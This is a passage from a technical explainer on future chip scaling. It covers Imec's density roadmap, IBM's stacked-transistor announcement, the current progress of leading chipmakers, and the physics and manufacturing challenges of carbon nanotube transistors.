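| A14 | 2028 | 45 | 115 | 5,175 | 1.2 |
| A10 | 2030–2031 | 42 | 98 | 4,116 | 1.5 |
| A7 | 2033 | 42 | 80 | 3,360 | 1.9 |
| A5 | 2035–2036 | 42 | 64 | 2,688 | 2.4 |
| A3 | 2038 | 39 | 50 | 1,950 | 3.2 |

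The footprint shrinks by a factor of about 3.2 in 13 years, so density doubles every 7.6 years. Doubling every two years would have increased density about 90-fold over the same period.

Gate pitch contributes a factor of only 1.2 and does not change between A10 and A5. The remaining factor of 2.6 comes from shorter cells, which go from six wiring tracks to three. Nanosheets can take the roadmap as far as A10, but three-track cells need CFETs. Imec considers CFETs the leading candidate for A7, although chipmakers could also push nanosheets further or divide a chip into stacked layers, each made with the most suitable process.

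The footprint is only a rough guide to density, because cells vary in width. Real processes also differ from Imec's figures. Intel's 18A has a footprint of 8,000 square nanometres, 26% larger than Imec's N2. Its high-performance cells are 190 nanometres high, which makes their footprint 50% larger than N2's.

The calculation also covers only logic. TSMC calculates chip density for a mix of 50% logic, 30% SRAM and 20% analogue circuits. If logic became 3.2 times as dense and nothing else shrank, such a chip would be only about 1.5 times as dense overall.

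Memory may do better than that. IT之家 reports that A14 will hold 48 million bits of SRAM per square millimetre, 1.28 times as many as N2P. Memory cells of the present size would have to cover the entire area to reach that density, so TSMC has presumably made the cell smaller, which would be the first clear reduction since the 5-nanometre generation.

The dates are also uncertain, since gates shrank much more slowly than the industry's 2013 roadmap projected. To reach A3's dimensions, manufacturers may need lithography machines (which print the circuit patterns) more advanced than any available now.

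### IBM's nanostack

On 25 June 2026, IBM announced what it called the first chip technology below 1 nanometre. IBM's *Introducing the first sub-1 nanometer node chip* acknowledges that the "0.7-nanometre" name does not describe the width of the wires. The equivalent name in Imec's scheme is A7.

The design, called nanostack, is a form of sequential CFET. IBM's researchers bond two wafers with a thin insulating layer between them and build n-type and p-type transistors at different levels. They stagger the transistors like bricks instead of placing one directly above the other. According to IBM's *What is a nanostack?*, either type can go on top. Because the two levels are separate, each can use the channel material that suits it best. A new material could therefore eventually enter production in one type of transistor without having to replace silicon in both at once.

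IBM (2026) lists three experimental results: bonding with a very thin insulator, separate control of the two channels, and a CMOS inverter that switched as expected. A single inverter shows that the structure works, but not that a whole processor would.

IBM's main comparisons are all with its own 2-nanometre research chip from 2021, not with the chips TSMC sells now. IBM puts the density at nearly 100 billion transistors on a chip the size of a fingernail, almost twice that of the older chip. That ratio agrees well with the factor of 1.9 for A7 in the table.

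IBM projects up to 50% more performance or 70% greater energy efficiency. These gains apply at different operating points, so a single chip would not achieve both at once, according to The Next Web (2026). IBM's explainer presents the two gains together and changes "70% greater efficiency" to "70% less energy consumption", which is a much larger claim. A chip that is 70% more efficient uses 41% less energy per operation. Using 70% less energy would make it 3.3 times as efficient, rather than 1.7 times. The 1.7 figure is safer because the press release cites a technical paper for it.

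IBM also estimates that an AI accelerator built this way could perform 9,000 trillion operations per second, six times as many as a popular accelerator today. Twice as many transistors running 50% faster would give a factor of three. IBM does not explain the remaining factor of two, which might come from a larger chip or a better design, for example. The 40% improvement in SRAM that IBM claims may matter more for AI, because memory has been shrinking so slowly.

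Manufacturers still have to solve several problems before production. The bonding layer has to conduct heat better, and the two wafers have to be very flat and precisely aligned. Manufacturers also need better ways to process the back and edges of the wafer, tools for examining the inside of three-dimensional structures, and software for designing them. IBM considers High-NA EUV lithography, the newest generation of machines for printing chip patterns, essential for reliable production. It can print wires spaced 16 nanometres apart in a single step, while older machines need several error-prone steps.

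IBM sees a path to production in five years at the earliest, which would be 2031. That seems optimistic. Five years after IBM announced its 2021 chip, the Japanese company Rapidus was still commercialising the technology, according to HotHardware's *IBM Just Shattered Moore's Law With Sub-1 Nanometer Chips*.

### What chipmakers are producing now

All three leading manufacturers now make nanosheet transistors, and none makes CFETs commercially.

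TSMC began volume production of N2, its first nanosheet process, in the fourth quarter of 2025. By July 2026, N2 made up 3% of the company's wafer revenue, according to MADBOXPC's *TSMC acelera el despliegue de su proceso de 2 nm* (2026). At the end of November, TSMC expected volume production of A16 to start around the turn of the year, with the first products about a year later. A14 should follow in 2028, and A13 and A12 in 2029. A12 adds backside power to A14. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* (2026) reports that TSMC does not plan to use High-NA EUV for any of them, although Imec expects the industry to adopt it at A14.

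Intel's 18A combines nanosheets with backside power and has been in production since 2025, mostly for Intel's own products. In November 2026 its chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, announced the first outside customer, who will use an improved version called 18A-P. *Intel signs its first outside 18A customer* (Stan, 2026) reports that 18A-P entered risk production, a stage of small trial batches, in June. Tan also said that 18A's yield had reached 70%, but *Intel signs first outside customer for its 18A chip process* (Rojas, 2026) notes that he did not specify which measure of yield. The share of working chips depends heavily on their size, so it is hard to tell from this figure how well 18A would work for a large AI processor.

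Samsung has made 2-nanometre chips since 2025. In October 2026 it planned to start producing a second-generation mobile chip by the end of the year and a major customer's product in the second half of 2027. It was still working to stabilise yields, according to a report on its earnings call (권, 2026, *삼성전자 "내년 8나노 이하 가동률 100% 넘을 것"…美 테일러 팹 가동*). Samsung's new factory in Taylor, Texas, should begin mass production in 2027. Tom's Hardware's *Samsung's fab roadmaps examined* names Tesla as the factory's main customer, for an AI chip called AI6.

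### More transistors, but how much less energy?

Imec and IBM emphasise that density will keep rising, with stacking taking over from shrinking. A more sceptical reading of the same evidence is that stacking makes chips more expensive and harder to cool without bringing back the old gains in energy per operation.

Optimists have a good case on density. Nanosheets and backside power are in production, and TSMC has plans with dates through 2029. TSMC expects A14 to be about 20% denser than N2, close to the 22% in Imec's roadmap. Higher density also saves some energy by shortening wires. If everything on a chip takes up half the area, distances shrink to about 71% of what they were, and so does the energy needed to move a bit between two circuits.

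Energy gains per generation are much smaller than they used to be. Each generation of Dennard scaling cut the energy of a switching event by 64% at a constant clock speed. TSMC advertises a power reduction of 25–30% from N3E to N2 at the same speed, and the same reduction from N2 to A14. Samsung's first 2-nanometre process improved efficiency by only 8% over its 3-nanometre generation, with 5% more performance and 5% less area, according to Fudzilla's *Samsung shows off its 2nm GAA performance* (2025).

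TSMC still forecasts substantial progress over the next few years. IT之家 reports that the company expects A12 to be 2.3 times as energy-efficient as N3P. N3P entered production in 2025 and A12 is due in 2029, so energy per operation would fall by about 19% a year, close to the rate of about 20% a year since Dennard scaling ended. However, this is a manufacturer's forecast for one of its best processes, and a whole chip will probably gain less because part of its energy goes into moving data.

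Progress looks slower after 2029. If nanostack is 1.7 times as efficient as a 2-nanometre chip and arrives between 2031 and 2033, energy per operation will have fallen by only 6–8% a year since 2025. If IBM's more generous version of the claim is right, the rate is 14–18%. IBM projects a smaller efficiency gain for the whole step from 2 to 0.7 nanometres than TSMC does for the step from N3P to A12, though the comparison is rough because the baselines differ.

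Heat would also increase. With twice as many transistors in the same area, each using 1/1.7 of the energy, a nanostack chip would give off about 18% more heat per unit area at the same speed. If designers chose the 50% increase in performance instead, and each transistor used as much power as before, heat per unit area would double. Some of that heat would have to escape through the bonding layer.

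The effect on cost is harder to judge, because neither Imec nor IBM has published cost figures. A new process lowers the cost per transistor only if density rises faster than the price of a wafer. A14's 20% gain in density would therefore save nothing per transistor if its wafers cost 20% more than N2's. IT之家 mentions forecasts that wafer prices will rise by up to 20% in 2027 alone, though strong demand may explain much of that. CFETs would add the cost of bonding and thinning wafers.

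The sceptical reading matters more for AI hardware because many data centres have a limited electricity supply. IBM projects that replacing 2-nanometre chips with nanostack chips would give an operator 1.7 times as much computation from the same power, even though each chip would hold almost twice as many transistors.

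## Why might carbon nanotubes make better transistors?

A carbon nanotube is about a nanometre thick, and electrons can travel along it with very little scattering. Nanotube transistors might therefore deliver as much current as silicon ones at a lower supply voltage, which would save energy. Experiments on single tubes support this. However, electrons tunnel more easily in nanotubes than in silicon, and a useful transistor needs many tubes side by side. The largest projected gain, a sevenfold improvement in energy-delay product, comes from simulations.

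### How the roll direction sets the band gap

A single-walled carbon nanotube has the structure of a graphene sheet rolled into a seamless cylinder. Two whole numbers, written (n,m), describe how the sheet rolls up. Start at one atom in the honeycomb and take n steps in one direction and m steps in another, 60 degrees away. Rolling the sheet so that the end point lands on the starting atom gives the (n,m) tube. Each step is 0.246 nanometres long, and the line from start to end becomes the tube's circumference, so the diameter is

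d = 0.246 nm × √(n² + nm + m²) / π

Flat graphene has no band gap, because electron waves with certain wavelengths and directions can conduct with almost no added energy. In a tube, an electron's wave has to join up with itself around the circumference, so only some waves fit. If n − m is divisible by 3, the waves that fit include those that conduct freely, and the tube behaves like a metal. Otherwise the tube is a semiconductor. Dividing n − m by 3 leaves a remainder of 0, 1 or 2 about equally often, so roughly a third of randomly grown tubes are metallic. A gate cannot turn these off, so manufacturers have to remove them.

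The band gap of a semiconducting tube is inversely proportional to its diameter:

E_g = 2 × γ × a / d

Here a is the distance between neighbouring carbon atoms, 0.142 nanometres, and γ is an energy that measures how easily electrons hop between them. Bharadwaj and colleagues set γ to 2.7 electronvolts and use the (13,0) tube as their standard example. This tube is a semiconductor because 13 is not divisible by 3. Its diameter is 0.246 × 13 / π = 1.02 nanometres, and its band gap is 2 × 2.7 × 0.142 / 1.02 = 0.75 electronvolts. An (8,8) tube is only 7% wider but is metallic.

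*A Compact Virtual-Source Model for Carbon Nanotube Field-Effect Transistors* (Lee, Pop and colleagues, 2015) uses a slightly larger γ of 3 electronvolts, which would give the same tube a gap of 0.84 electronvolts. Both gaps are smaller than silicon's 1.1 electronvolts.

Wide nanotubes leak more current because their band gaps are small, while very narrow ones have band gaps so large that current does not flow easily into them from a metal contact. Bharadwaj and colleagues put the best diameter for logic at 0.9 to 1.3 nanometres.

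### A thin channel with little scattering

A short channel has to be thin, but silicon loses mobility when it is thinner than about 3 nanometres, partly because its thickness varies. A nanotube is naturally about 1 nanometre thick, and its diameter stays the same along its length, so the gate can control it well without this loss of mobility.

The benefit shows up in measurements of short-channel effects. *Band-to-Band Tunneling Leakage Current Characterization and Projection in Carbon Nanotube Transistors*, by Lin, Gilardi and colleagues, gives drain-induced barrier lowering of 45 millivolts per volt for a typical silicon FinFET and 20 for a nanotube transistor. It gives a subthreshold swing of 69 millivolts per decade for the FinFET and 65 for the nanotube transistor. The swing improves only slightly because silicon is already close to the limit of 60.

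A thin channel also reduces unwanted capacitance. In modern silicon transistors, more than 70% of the capacitance is parasitic, meaning it comes from around the channel, such as from the space between the gate and the source and drain. In their review *Carbon nanotube transistors*, Franklin, Hersam and Wong expect parasitic capacitance to be much smaller in nanotube transistors.

The other main advantage is near-ballistic transport, in which most electrons cross the channel without scattering. In ordinary silicon, a vibration of the crystal can deflect an electron in any direction, but in a nanotube the electron can only continue forwards or turn back. Turning back requires a large change in momentum, which most low-energy vibrations cannot supply.

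In *High-Field, Quasi-Ballistic Transport in Short Carbon Nanotubes*, Javey, Guo and colleagues measured how far electrons travel before they turn back. They put palladium contacts on metallic tubes between 10 nanometres and several micrometres long. At low voltage, the average distance was about 300 nanometres, far longer than a modern transistor's channel. At high voltage, it fell to about 15 nanometres because the electrons had enough energy to set off stronger vibrations in the tube.

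The share of electrons that get through is roughly l / (l + L), where l is this average distance and L is the length of the tube. For a 12-nanometre channel, that gives 96% at low voltage and 56% at high voltage. Nanotubes therefore come closest to ideal behaviour at low voltages, which is also where they could save the most energy.

Electrons also enter the channel faster in nanotube transistors. Bharadwaj and colleagues list an injection velocity of about 4 × 10⁷ centimetres per second for nanotubes and 1 × 10⁷ for silicon FinFETs. Holes move as easily as electrons in a nanotube, so p-type transistors can in principle be as good as n-type ones.

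### How much current can a tube carry?

Even a perfect nanotube has some resistance, because it offers electrons only a few paths. Its conductance cannot exceed

G = 4e²/h ≈ 155 microsiemens

where e is the charge of an electron and h is Planck's constant. This corresponds to a resistance of about 6.5 kilohms, however short the tube is.

The stronger vibrations set a second limit. An electron that has gained about 0.16 electronvolts can excite one of them, and it then often reverses direction. In a long tube, the current therefore stops rising at about 25 microamperes (155 microsiemens × 0.16 volts). Bharadwaj and colleagues give a range of 25 to 30 microamperes.

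This limit is less strict for short tubes. Javey and colleagues passed up to 70 microamperes through a tube 10 nanometres long, while a 300-nanometre section of the same tube reached only 25. But the short section needed about 2.6 volts to carry that much, several times the supply voltage of a modern chip. *10 to 50 nm Long Quasi Ballistic Carbon Nanotube Devices* reports that a short semiconducting tube carried about 20 microamperes at a more realistic 0.4 volts. Franklin, Hersam and Wong assume about 10 microamperes per tube.

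A single tube is therefore not enough for a logic transistor. Engineers compare transistors by current per micrometre of width, and Lee and colleagues took 1.33 milliamperes per micrometre as their target, from the industry's 2013 roadmap. The number of tubes needed depends on how much current each one carries:

| Current per tube (µA) | Tubes needed per micrometre | Spacing between tube centres (nm) |
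|---|---|---|
| 15 | 89 | 11 |
| 10 | 133 | 7.5 |
| 7.4 | 180 | 5.6 |

The last row comes from Lee and colleagues' model, which they fitted to measurements. They assumed contacts 12.9 nanometres long, which would add about 70 kilohms to each tube, more than ten times the resistance of a perfect tube. Without any contact resistance, 40 tubes per micrometre would be enough, but each would have to carry 33 microamperes, so this figure is better understood as a theoretical limit than as a practical target.

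Contacts have improved since then. Lin and colleagues cite resistances of 6.5 kilohms per tube for p-type contacts 10 nanometres long and 5.1 kilohms for n-type contacts 20 nanometres long. If manufacturers could make such contacts reliably, they could use fewer tubes, but Franklin, Hersam and Wong still set a target of more than 200 tubes per micrometre for high-performance chips.

Packing tubes more closely has a drawback, because neighbouring tubes partly shield each other from the gate. One layer of tubes may also not be enough to match nanosheet transistors, which already stack several channels. Some nanotube designs therefore use several layers.

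Quantum capacitance limits how much charge the gate can draw into each tube. A nanotube has few states for electrons to occupy at any given energy, so adding charge takes extra voltage. The effect is the same as connecting a second capacitor in series with the gate insulator:

1/C_total = 1/C_insulator + 1/C_quantum

Bharadwaj and colleagues calculate a quantum capacitance of about 390 attofarads (10⁻¹⁸ farads) per micrometre of tube. Franklin, Hersam and Wong set a target of 294 for the insulator. The two capacitances act in series, so the total is 168, and doubling the insulator's capacitance would raise it by only 40%. A thinner insulator therefore increases the current less than it would in silicon, though the low total capacitance reduces the energy used each time the transistor switches.

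### Why nanotubes leak

The properties that make nanotubes fast also make tunnelling easier. Their electrons have a low effective mass, and their band gap is small. In the model Lee and colleagues use, the probability of tunnelling from source to drain is

T ≈ exp(−2π × E_g × t / (h × v))

where v is the speed of electrons in the tube, about 10⁶ metres per second, and t is an effective barrier width that is never greater than the barrier's actual width. For a tube 1.2 nanometres wide, with a gap of 0.71 electronvolts, the exponent is at best −1.08 per nanometre. The corresponding value in the earlier silicon example was −3.16. With a 10-nanometre barrier, the tunnelling probability is therefore at least 2 × 10⁻⁵ in the nanotube, compared with 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ in silicon. Both figures are rough, but the difference is large.

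Lee and colleagues conclude that a nanotube transistor's gate cannot be much shorter than 11 nanometres if leakage is to stay within 100 nanoamperes per micrometre. IBM's 2021 silicon design already had 12-nanometre gates. On this estimate, nanotubes would not allow much shorter gates, even though the gate controls them well. Narrower tubes would allow a shorter gate but have higher contact resistance.

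Electrons can also tunnel across the band gap where the channel meets the drain. Lin and colleagues measured this leakage in nine p-type transistors, each with a single tube and a gate 70 nanometres long, long enough to make source-to-drain tunnelling negligible. At 0.5 volts, a gap wider by 0.25 electronvolts reduced the minimum leakage about 1,000-fold. Raising the voltage from 0.5 to 0.7 volts increased the minimum leakage more than tenfold. Changing the threshold voltage does not lower this minimum.

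Lin and colleagues found that a high-performance chip with 250 tubes per micrometre, running at 0.5 volts, needs tubes with a band gap of at least 0.58 electronvolts. A low-power chip needs a gap of at least 0.88 electronvolts, which means tubes slightly less than 1 nanometre wide. AI accelerators could probably use wider tubes, which have smaller gaps, because they are high-performance chips that spend much of their time computing. Even so, the results are another reason to run nanotube transistors at low voltage.

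### What the best devices have achieved

Three sets of experiments are central to the case for nanotubes. *Sub-10 nm Carbon Nanotube Transistor* (Franklin, Han and colleagues at IBM, 2011) describes the first nanotube transistor with a channel shorter than 10 nanometres. *Scaling carbon nanotube complementary transistors to 5-nm gate lengths* (Qiu and colleagues at Peking University, 2017) describes transistors with gates shortened to 5 nanometres and contacts made of graphene. *Aligned carbon nanotube integrated circuit downsizing toward a sub-10 nm node* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2022), from the same Peking University group, describes transistors built from dense arrays of parallel tubes.

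| Device | Channel or gate length (nm) | Number of tubes | Drain voltage (V) | Current | Swing (mV/decade) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Franklin and colleagues | 9 | 1 | 0.5 | About 3 µA | 94 |
| Qiu and colleagues | 5 | 1 | 0.4 | More than Intel's silicon at 0.7 V | Typically 73 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 85 | About 300 per µm | 0.8 | 2.24 mA per µm | 178 |

The size of the IBM nanotube transistor's advantage over silicon depends on how one measures width. Dividing the current by the tube's diameter gives 2,410 microamperes per micrometre, about five times the best silicon result in the comparison, but this assumes that tubes can be packed with no gaps between them. The IBM team considered it more realistic to assume one nanotube every 5 nanometres and one silicon nanowire every 20 nanometres. At those spacings, the nanotubes deliver 630 microamperes per micrometre and the nanowires 300,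 which reduces the advantage to about a factor of two.

This second comparison is the fairest, because it uses the same voltages and similar channel lengths for both materials. But it compares a projected array of nanotubes with projected arrays of silicon wires, and the silicon devices come from papers published between 2002 and 2009.

Qiu and colleagues' result suggests a large energy saving, because lowering the voltage from 0.7 to 0.4 volts cuts switching energy by 67% if the capacitance stays the same. The silicon in this comparison was Intel's 14-nanometre generation, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Scientists: Carbon Nanotubes Would Outperform Silicon Transistors at the Same Scale*. Team leader Lian-Mao Peng gave a switching delay of 70 femtoseconds (10⁻¹⁵ seconds) for a 10-nanometre nanotube device and 220 femtoseconds for Intel's.

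Those delays include only the gate's capacitance, not the wires', and the comparison is between a single laboratory tube and a transistor from a commercial process. Peng thought in 2017 that nanotubes had a good chance of replacing silicon at the 5-nanometre generation by 2022. Chipmakers instead used silicon for that generation and for the 2-nanometre one.

Zhang and colleagues measured the current of whole arrays, so they did not have to project it from a single tube. Their transistor with a gate pitch of 175 nanometres carried more current than silicon transistors of the 45-nanometre generation, which have a pitch of 160 nanometres. A smaller version, with a pitch of 61 nanometres and a 35-nanometre gate, reached 2.43 milliamperes per micrometre at 0.8 volts, comparable to p-type silicon transistors of the 10-nanometre generation.

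However, these currents do not show that the arrays could replace silicon at the same supply voltage. Zhang and colleagues took the on-current at the highest gate voltage they applied, about 2.2 volts for the larger device, although the drain was at only 0.8 volts. With a swing of 178 millivolts per decade, changing the current by a factor of 100,000 would take at least 0.89 volts on the gate, which is more than the supply voltage of many modern chips. Zhang and colleagues attribute the large swing to tubes piled on top of each other and to defects where the tubes meet the gate insulator. All their transistors were p-type.

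The arrays were also much slower than single tubes. Zhang and colleagues measured an injection velocity of 1.1 × 10⁷ centimetres per second with 30-nanometre gates, compared with 3 × 10⁷ for individual tubes. They found that the arrays were faster than silicon at the same gate length, but by much less than expected from single-tube results.

### Where the sevenfold projection comes from

The most ambitious estimate for nanotube logic is an energy-delay product up to seven times better than silicon's at the 2-nanometre node. It comes from work by researchers at Stanford University and Imec, presented in *Extended Scale Length Theory Targeting Low-Dimensional FETs* (Gilardi, Chehab and colleagues, 2021). Gilardi's Stanford doctoral thesis, *Design technology co-optimization of energy-efficient digital logic using carbon nanotubes* (2024), describes how fast models of the transistor's physics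 let researchers run more than 350,000 simulations in a few days to search for the best combination of dimensions, materials and voltage.

The thesis's model predicts minimum leakage to within a factor of three of detailed quantum simulations, whereas earlier models could underestimate it badly. The projection therefore already accounts for leakage, the main weakness of nanotubes.

Stanford University's *Carbon Nanotube Field-Effect Transistors* attributes the gain partly to a current density 1.8 times that of Imec's 2-nanometre silicon nanosheets. A nanotube transistor could therefore deliver the same current at a lower supply voltage and with fewer stacked channels, which would also reduce capacitance.

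A simple calculation shows how such changes could add up to a factor of seven. Energy per switch is proportional to C × V² and delay to C × V / I, so

energy × delay ∝ C² × V³ / I

If the current stays the same, halving the capacitance and lowering the voltage by 17% cuts energy by a factor of 2.9 and delay by a factor of 2.4, which improves the energy-delay product sevenfold. These numbers are illustrative, not Gilardi's. Because part of the improvement comes from shorter delay, a sevenfold gain in energy-delay product is not a sevenfold gain in FLOP per joule.

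The gain for a whole chip would be smaller still. Franklin, Hersam and Wong show the projection for a ring oscillator, a test circuit that connects inverters in a loop. A processor also has to charge long wires, and a new channel material does not reduce their capacitance. In the example above, the saving on charging the wires would be only the 31% that comes from the lower voltage.

The projection also depends on combining many of the best results in one device. Franklin, Hersam and Wong list the requirements: a gate that surrounds each tube, more than 250 well-aligned tubes per micrometre, several layers of tubes, doped regions beside the gate, and gates and contacts shorter than 10 nanometres. Researchers had demonstrated each of these separately, but not together. The gate would also be shorter than the 11 nanometres that Lee and colleagues considered the practical minimum for tubes 1.2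 nanometres wide. The gate pitch would be 35 nanometres, tighter than the 39 nanometres Imec expects silicon to reach in 2038.

In *High-performance and low parasitic capacitance CNT MOSFET*, Li, Chao and colleagues (2023) later combined a dense array with doped regions less than 20 nanometres long. Their p-type transistor carried about 1.2 milliamperes per micrometre at 0.75 volts, close to Lee and colleagues' target. But its gate was 50 nanometres long and its gate pitch was 160 nanometres, more than four times what the projection requires.

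A transistor that small would also contain very few tubes. The design's active width of 20 nanometres holds only five tubes per layer at a density of 250 per micrometre. In a transistor with one layer, a single missing tube would reduce the current by about 20%.

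## What makes carbon nanotube chips hard to manufacture?

A silicon chip is made from a slice of one large crystal, so the material for every transistor is already pure and in place, whereas a nanotube chip starts as a powder of tangled tubes, about a third of them metallic. The manufacturer has to remove the metallic tubes, lay the others side by side at an even spacing, attach metal contacts, make both n-type and p-type transistors, and coat the tubes with an insulator that does not naturally stick to them. Researchers have at least one working method for each step, and two commercial factories have made nanotube transistors on full wafers, but with unaligned tubes. The dense, aligned arrays that might outperform silicon have been made only in laboratories, and they are not yet pure or regular enough for a large AI chip.

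### Removing the metallic tubes

Ideally, manufacturers would grow only semiconducting tubes. Tubes grow from metal particles in a hot, carbon-rich gas, and the size and shape of each particle influence the structure of its tube. Most particles change shape at the growth temperature, so every batch is a mixture of metallic and semiconducting tubes. Franklin, Hersam and Wong describe several ways researchers have tried to control growth, including using tungsten-cobalt particles that keep their shape and using pieces of finished tube as seeds. None of these methods is selective enough for a wafer of transistors, so researchers sort the tubes after growing them.

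Many groups sort the tubes by mixing them with a polymer in a solvent such as toluene and shaking the mixture with ultrasound. A suitable polymer wraps around semiconducting tubes much more readily than around metallic ones. The wrapped tubes stay suspended while the bare ones clump together, and a centrifuge removes the clumps. Repeating the process makes the remaining tubes purer.

Another method uses two water-based solutions that do not mix. Bharadwaj and colleagues report that semiconducting tubes collect in the solution containing polyethylene glycol and metallic tubes in the one containing dextran, and that the resulting purity is above 99.99%.

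The polymer used to sort the nanotubes must then be removed. Residue gets between the tubes and their contacts, weakens the gate's control and obstructs the current. In *High-Density Horizontal Arrays of Single-Chirality Carbon Nanotubes*, Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) removed it by heating their wafers in hydrogen and argon. A plasma treatment presented in 2025 also cleaned the tubes and improved the transistors, although its developers wanted the transistors for detecting DNA.

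### How many metallic tubes can a chip tolerate?

If a share p of the tubes is semiconducting and each transistor contains N tubes, the chance that a transistor has at least one metallic tube is

1 − p^N

With ten tubes per transistor, this gives:

| Semiconducting purity | Transistors with a metallic tube | Number on a chip with 100 billion transistors |
|---|---|---|
| 67% (unsorted) | 98% | 98 billion |
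| 99.9% | 1% | 1 billion |
| 99.99% | 0.1% | 100 million |
| 99.9999% | 0.001% | 1 million |
| 99.999999% | 0.00001% | 10,000 |
| 99.9999999999% | 0.000000001% | 1 |

To keep the expected number of affected transistors below one, the manufacturer would need less than one metallic tube in a trillion. A tube often runs through several transistors. At a gate pitch of 48 nanometres, a tube 1 micrometre long passes under about 20 gates. Affected transistors therefore occur in clusters, although their average number stays the same.

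A metallic tube conducts whether the transistor is on or off. If one tube in ten is metallic, the off-current is roughly a tenth of the on-current, when it should be about a hundred-thousandth. If each of the 100 million metallic tubes in the 99.99% row carries 10 microamperes at 0.5 volts, and half of the affected transistors are off at any moment, the metallic tubes in those transistors would waste about 250 watts. At 99.999% purity the waste would be 25 watts, which would probably be acceptable in a large AI chip.

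Metallic tubes can also cause errors. A logic gate should bring its output close to either the supply voltage or ground, but a metallic tube in the transistor that is supposed to be off pulls the output partway toward the opposite level. This reduces the noise margin, which is the amount by which a signal can be wrong before the next gate misreads it.

In the MIT doctoral thesis *A Manufacturing Methodology for Carbon Nanotube-based Digital Systems*, Lau (2022) calculates that controlling noise requires much purer nanotubes than controlling leakage. A purity of 99.999% keeps the loss in energy-delay product to 5%, but a circuit of one million logic gates needs a purity of about 99.999999% to have a 99% chance of meeting every noise margin.

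Even measuring such purities is difficult. Franklin, Hersam and Wong set a goal of more than 99.9999% semiconducting tubes for high-performance chips, but the usual optical methods cannot detect metallic tubes below about 0.1%. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one tube in a million is metallic, a laboratory would have to test about 3 million tubes electrically and find no metallic ones.

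Some earlier groups used a high voltage to burn out the metallic tubes on the finished wafer. This works but adds processing steps. Lau instead looked for a way to design circuits that tolerate the remaining metallic tubes.

### Laying the tubes side by side

High-performance chips need about 200 parallel tubes per micrometre, or one every 5 nanometres. But sorted tubes float in a liquid, and if a manufacturer simply dips a wafer into it, the tubes stick to the wafer at random angles.

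In 2020, a group at Peking University introduced a better method, dimension-limited self-alignment. Tubes collect at the boundary between two organic liquids, which confines them to a thin sheet and crowds them together until they turn parallel. As the researchers slowly pull a wafer out of the liquid, the tubes settle on the wafer along the line where the liquid meets it. The group obtained 100 to 200 tubes per micrometre on a wafer 10 centimetres across, aligned to within 9 degrees.

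Liu and colleagues, also at Peking University, now use differences in surface tension to move the tubes. They mix two liquids, one of which evaporates more slowly and has a higher surface tension. At the edge of the mixture, the faster liquid evaporates first, so the surface tension there rises and draws liquid towards the edge, carrying tubes with it. The tubes crowd together, line up and settle on the wafer. With pure toluene, which cannot produce this flow, the tubes did not line up.

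The new arrays have 100 to 200 tubes per micrometre and an average misalignment of 9 degrees, so by these two measures they are no better than those of 2020. The method is an advance because it also works with water-based solutions, the main source of tubes with a single (n,m) structure. Tubes with the same structure have the same band gap, which should make transistors more alike. One of the structures, (9,8), has a diameter of 1.15 nanometres, within the best range for logic. Another, (6,5), is only 0.75 nanometres wide and would be harder to connect to metal. So far the group has used its single-structure arrays for optical experiments. It made its transistors from polymer-sorted tubes, and they carried 0.8 milliamperes per micrometre at 1 volt.

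A tube misaligned by 9 degrees ends up 1.9 nanometres to the side across a 12-nanometre channel, more than a third of the distance to its neighbour. Over a full micrometre the offset is almost 160 nanometres, so the tube will cross others unless they are tilted the same way. Where two tubes cross, one lifts the other away from the wafer, and the gate controls the two differently. Tubes also attract each other and form bundles, in which the outer tubes shield the inner ones from the gate.

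Uneven spacing changes the number of tubes in each transistor. If tubes landed independently of one another, with an average of ten per transistor, the number would typically vary by √10, or about three tubes, and the current by about 30%. The chance of a transistor getting no tube at all would be e⁻¹⁰, or about 0.0045%, so a chip with 100 billion transistors would have about 4.5 million that didn't work. A good average density is therefore not enough, although self-aligned arrays are more regular than this because crowded tubes push each other into place.

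Short strands of DNA can act as a template that holds tubes about 10 nanometres apart, but only over very small areas. Another option is to grow parallel tubes on a crystal and transfer them to the wafer, repeating the transfer to increase the density. The Stanford thesis *Low contact resistance and dense assembly towards high drive current carbon nanotube transistors* suggests that this method could reach 200 tubes per micrometre. However, the density of the grown tubes depends strongly on the thickness of the catalyst film, and tubes on a crystal cannot be sorted in a liquid.

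Packing tubes more densely does not increase the current in proportion. In 2024 a team led by Peking University presented a transistor with about 400 tubes per micrometre and a current of 2.45 milliamperes per micrometre, according to Semiconductor Digest. That is about 6 microamperes per tube, less than the 10 that Franklin, Hersam and Wong assume.

TSMC is working with Stanford on aligning nanotubes from solution. Stanford's *Highly Aligned CNTs as a High-Performance Channel Material* lists controlling the spacing and uniformity of the tubes across the wafer as the main challenges. Density is no longer the main problem, since several groups have reached or passed the target density.

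### Connecting metal to the tubes

In the usual contact, metal lies on top of the tube, and electrons cross a tiny gap between them along the length of the overlap. With less overlap, fewer electrons get across. According to Bharadwaj and colleagues, this becomes a bottleneck when the overlap is about 10 nanometres long. A transistor with a gate pitch below 40 nanometres has room for little more than that.

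The alternative is to bond metal to the open end of the tube. Researchers at IBM did this with molybdenum, which reacts with the carbon to form a carbide. The resistance of such a contact does not depend on its length, but in IBM's devices it was 36 kilohms per tube. At a current of 10 microamperes, the voltage loss is 0.36 volts, about half the supply voltage of a modern chip. At the theoretical minimum of 6.5 kilohms, the loss would be 0.065 volts.

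Even short contacts on top of the tube have come close to this minimum. In *High-Performance Highly-Scaled Carbon Nanotube Transistors*, TSMC's Greg Pitner lists low-resistance contacts, both p-type and n-type, as short as 10 nanometres. These results come from transistors with a single tube. Franklin, Hersam and Wong note that even the best p-type contacts need higher yield and better reproducibility.

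Transistors made from arrays of nanotubes lag behind those made from single tubes. In the dense p-type transistors that Li and colleagues at Stanford and TSMC presented in 2023, the resistance outside the channel stayed at about 250 ohm-micrometres as they shortened the contacts from 100 to 20 nanometres, which is encouraging. But at the transistor's current of 1.2 milliamperes per micrometre, this resistance uses up 0.3 of the 0.75 volts applied.

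Contacts are a problem even in much larger devices. In *Evaluating Uniformity, Contact Geometries, and Size Scaling in Carbon Nanotube Thin-Film Transistors*, Doherty, Smith and colleagues (2025) write that variability and contact resistance often limit transistors made from nanotube films.

The choice of metal largely determines whether electrons or holes can enter the tube. What matters is the metal's work function, the energy needed to remove an electron from it. For the (13,0) tube, Bharadwaj and colleagues estimate the barriers as

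electron barrier = work function − 4.3 eV

hole barrier = 5.05 eV − work function

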